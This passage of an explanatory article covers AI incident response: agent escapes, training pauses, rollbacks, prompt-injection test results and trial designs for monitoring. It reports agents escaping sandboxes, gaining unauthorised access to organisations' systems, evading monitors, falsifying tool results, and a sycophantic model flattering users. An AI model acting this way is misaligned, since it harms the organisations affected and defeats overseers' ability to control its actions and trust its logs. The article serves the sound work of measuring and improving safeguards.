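Agents also became more likely to join the board as they spent longer reasoning. This is only a correlation, since agents spend longer on harder tasks, but it still suggests that an agent should have an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

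### How long other failures went unnoticed

At least one delay was longer than nine days. In June 2026, an agent opened files in a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. By contrast, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

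Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The early July count of incidents was therefore probably far too low.

Even two hours is enough time to copy a database, but faster detection still limits how far an agent can get, and it could have done so on July 19.

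### Two pauses in training

OpenAI has also paused model training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It later said the wider response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

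The August measures didn't prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1, now with internet access blocked. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

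The best evidence that the second pause was useful comes from tests OpenAI ran during it, in which teams of its own agents broke out of their restricted environments by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws, which a misbehaving agent might have used later. It could probably have run the same tests without a pause, but the pause kept the most capable models out of training while the flaws were unfixed.

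In its summary of the tests, OpenAI says only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist, and the agents in July were very persistent. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

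### Rolling back a version

With a version rollback, the delay is mostly in noticing the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing doubtful ideas. According to OpenAI's account that May, its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

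The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard against this fault because people tend to like flattery. When a trial measures whether users like a model, the model's score can rise as the problem gets worse.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and saw within two days that something was wrong. Late on April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, in effect adding a reminder to every session. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

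Anthropic's September 2025 account describes a slower response. Three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse since August. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 and far more after Anthropic made a routine change on August 29 to how it distributed traffic. Another occasionally put stray foreign characters into answers.

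Anthropic's regular tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change.

The table adds the three changes that degraded Claude Code in 2026.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
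|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 25, 2025 | April 29 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code's old reasoning repeatedly cleared | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to write less in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

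(The September 4 date is when Anthropic began to deploy the fix. It took about two more weeks to reach every platform.)

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to many users at once, which helps explain the quick response. The server bug at first affected a small share of requests and took a month to fix. A small, intermittent fault generates fewer complaints, and staff can easily mistake them for routine ones.

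A rollback almost certainly works when the new version is the cause, because it restores behaviour that the operator already knows. It doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as bad advice that users followed. Neither company published an estimate of the harm done before the rollback or avoided by it.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

To count the harm an intervention prevents, an operator has to know what would have happened without it. A blocked command might have failed anyway, or the user might have stopped it. The agent might also have reached the same result another way after the block. For example, a monitor might block 1,000 actions, of which 170 are harmful. If 40% of those 170 would have failed or been stopped anyway, and the agent gets around the block in 20% of the rest, the monitor has prevented about 82 harmful acts.

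Counting failed attacks can overstate how many a safeguard prevented, as a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each one ten times per model. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But even with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attacks succeeded without the checks, so auto mode prevented about two successful attacks.

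In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with automatic review. That is a fall from 137 successes to 42. OpenAI's safeguard had the worse final result but prevented about 95 successful attacks, because the model it protected was easier to fool. (The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its review system.)

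A company that monitors its agents poorly will miss some harm and record few incidents, so it may look safer than one that monitors them well. OpenAI's count of affected organisations, for example, rose because the company went back and checked.

Investigating what happened is also expensive. Over six days, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

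The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received. An operator that wants to count incidents needs a log that the agent can't change.

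### What a randomised comparison would need

A fairer method is to assign intervention policies at random and compare the results. For example, an alarm could pause the session in one group and only send a reminder in the other. Without random assignment, the groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes, but if customers chose the mode themselves, that may be because more active teams were keener to adopt it.

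The operator should probably randomise whole teams or workspaces instead of single sessions. Agents in supposedly separate sessions can influence one another, as they did in July, and a user who often sees false alarms in one session may dismiss alarms in the next. The same monitor should run in both groups, so that the groups differ only in the response to its alarms.

Graders should then check both groups for harm in the same way, without knowing which policy applied. They need to check the flagged sessions and a random sample of those that raised no alarm, and record lost work and waiting time as well as harm.

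Such a trial has to be very large, because serious harm is rare. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of harm under the two policies, the number of sessions needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If 5 sessions in 10,000 cause serious harm and the better policy halves that, each group needs about 94,000 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Randomising by team increases the number, because sessions within a team tend to be alike. With 20 sessions per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 273,000 sessions.

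The operator can grade fewer sessions by randomising them only after the monitor flags them. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of sessions, including 4 of every 5 harmful ones. Then 2% of flagged sessions would cause harm, and detecting a policy that halves this rate takes about 2,300 flagged sessions per group. That still requires about 231,000 sessions in total, but graders have to examine only about 4,600 closely. This design doesn't measure harm that the monitor misses, and it works only if the sessions don't affect one another.

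An operator can't responsibly leave half of the alarms unanswered when they concern the most dangerous actions. It could instead compare two responses that both stop the action, such as pausing it until a person reviews it and blocking it automatically with an explanation. It could also stage incidents in isolated copies of its systems, where an unanswered alarm does no harm, though agents may behave differently there. For minor problems, such as formatting errors or wasted steps, a group with no intervention is acceptable, and the trial can be much smaller because these problems are common.
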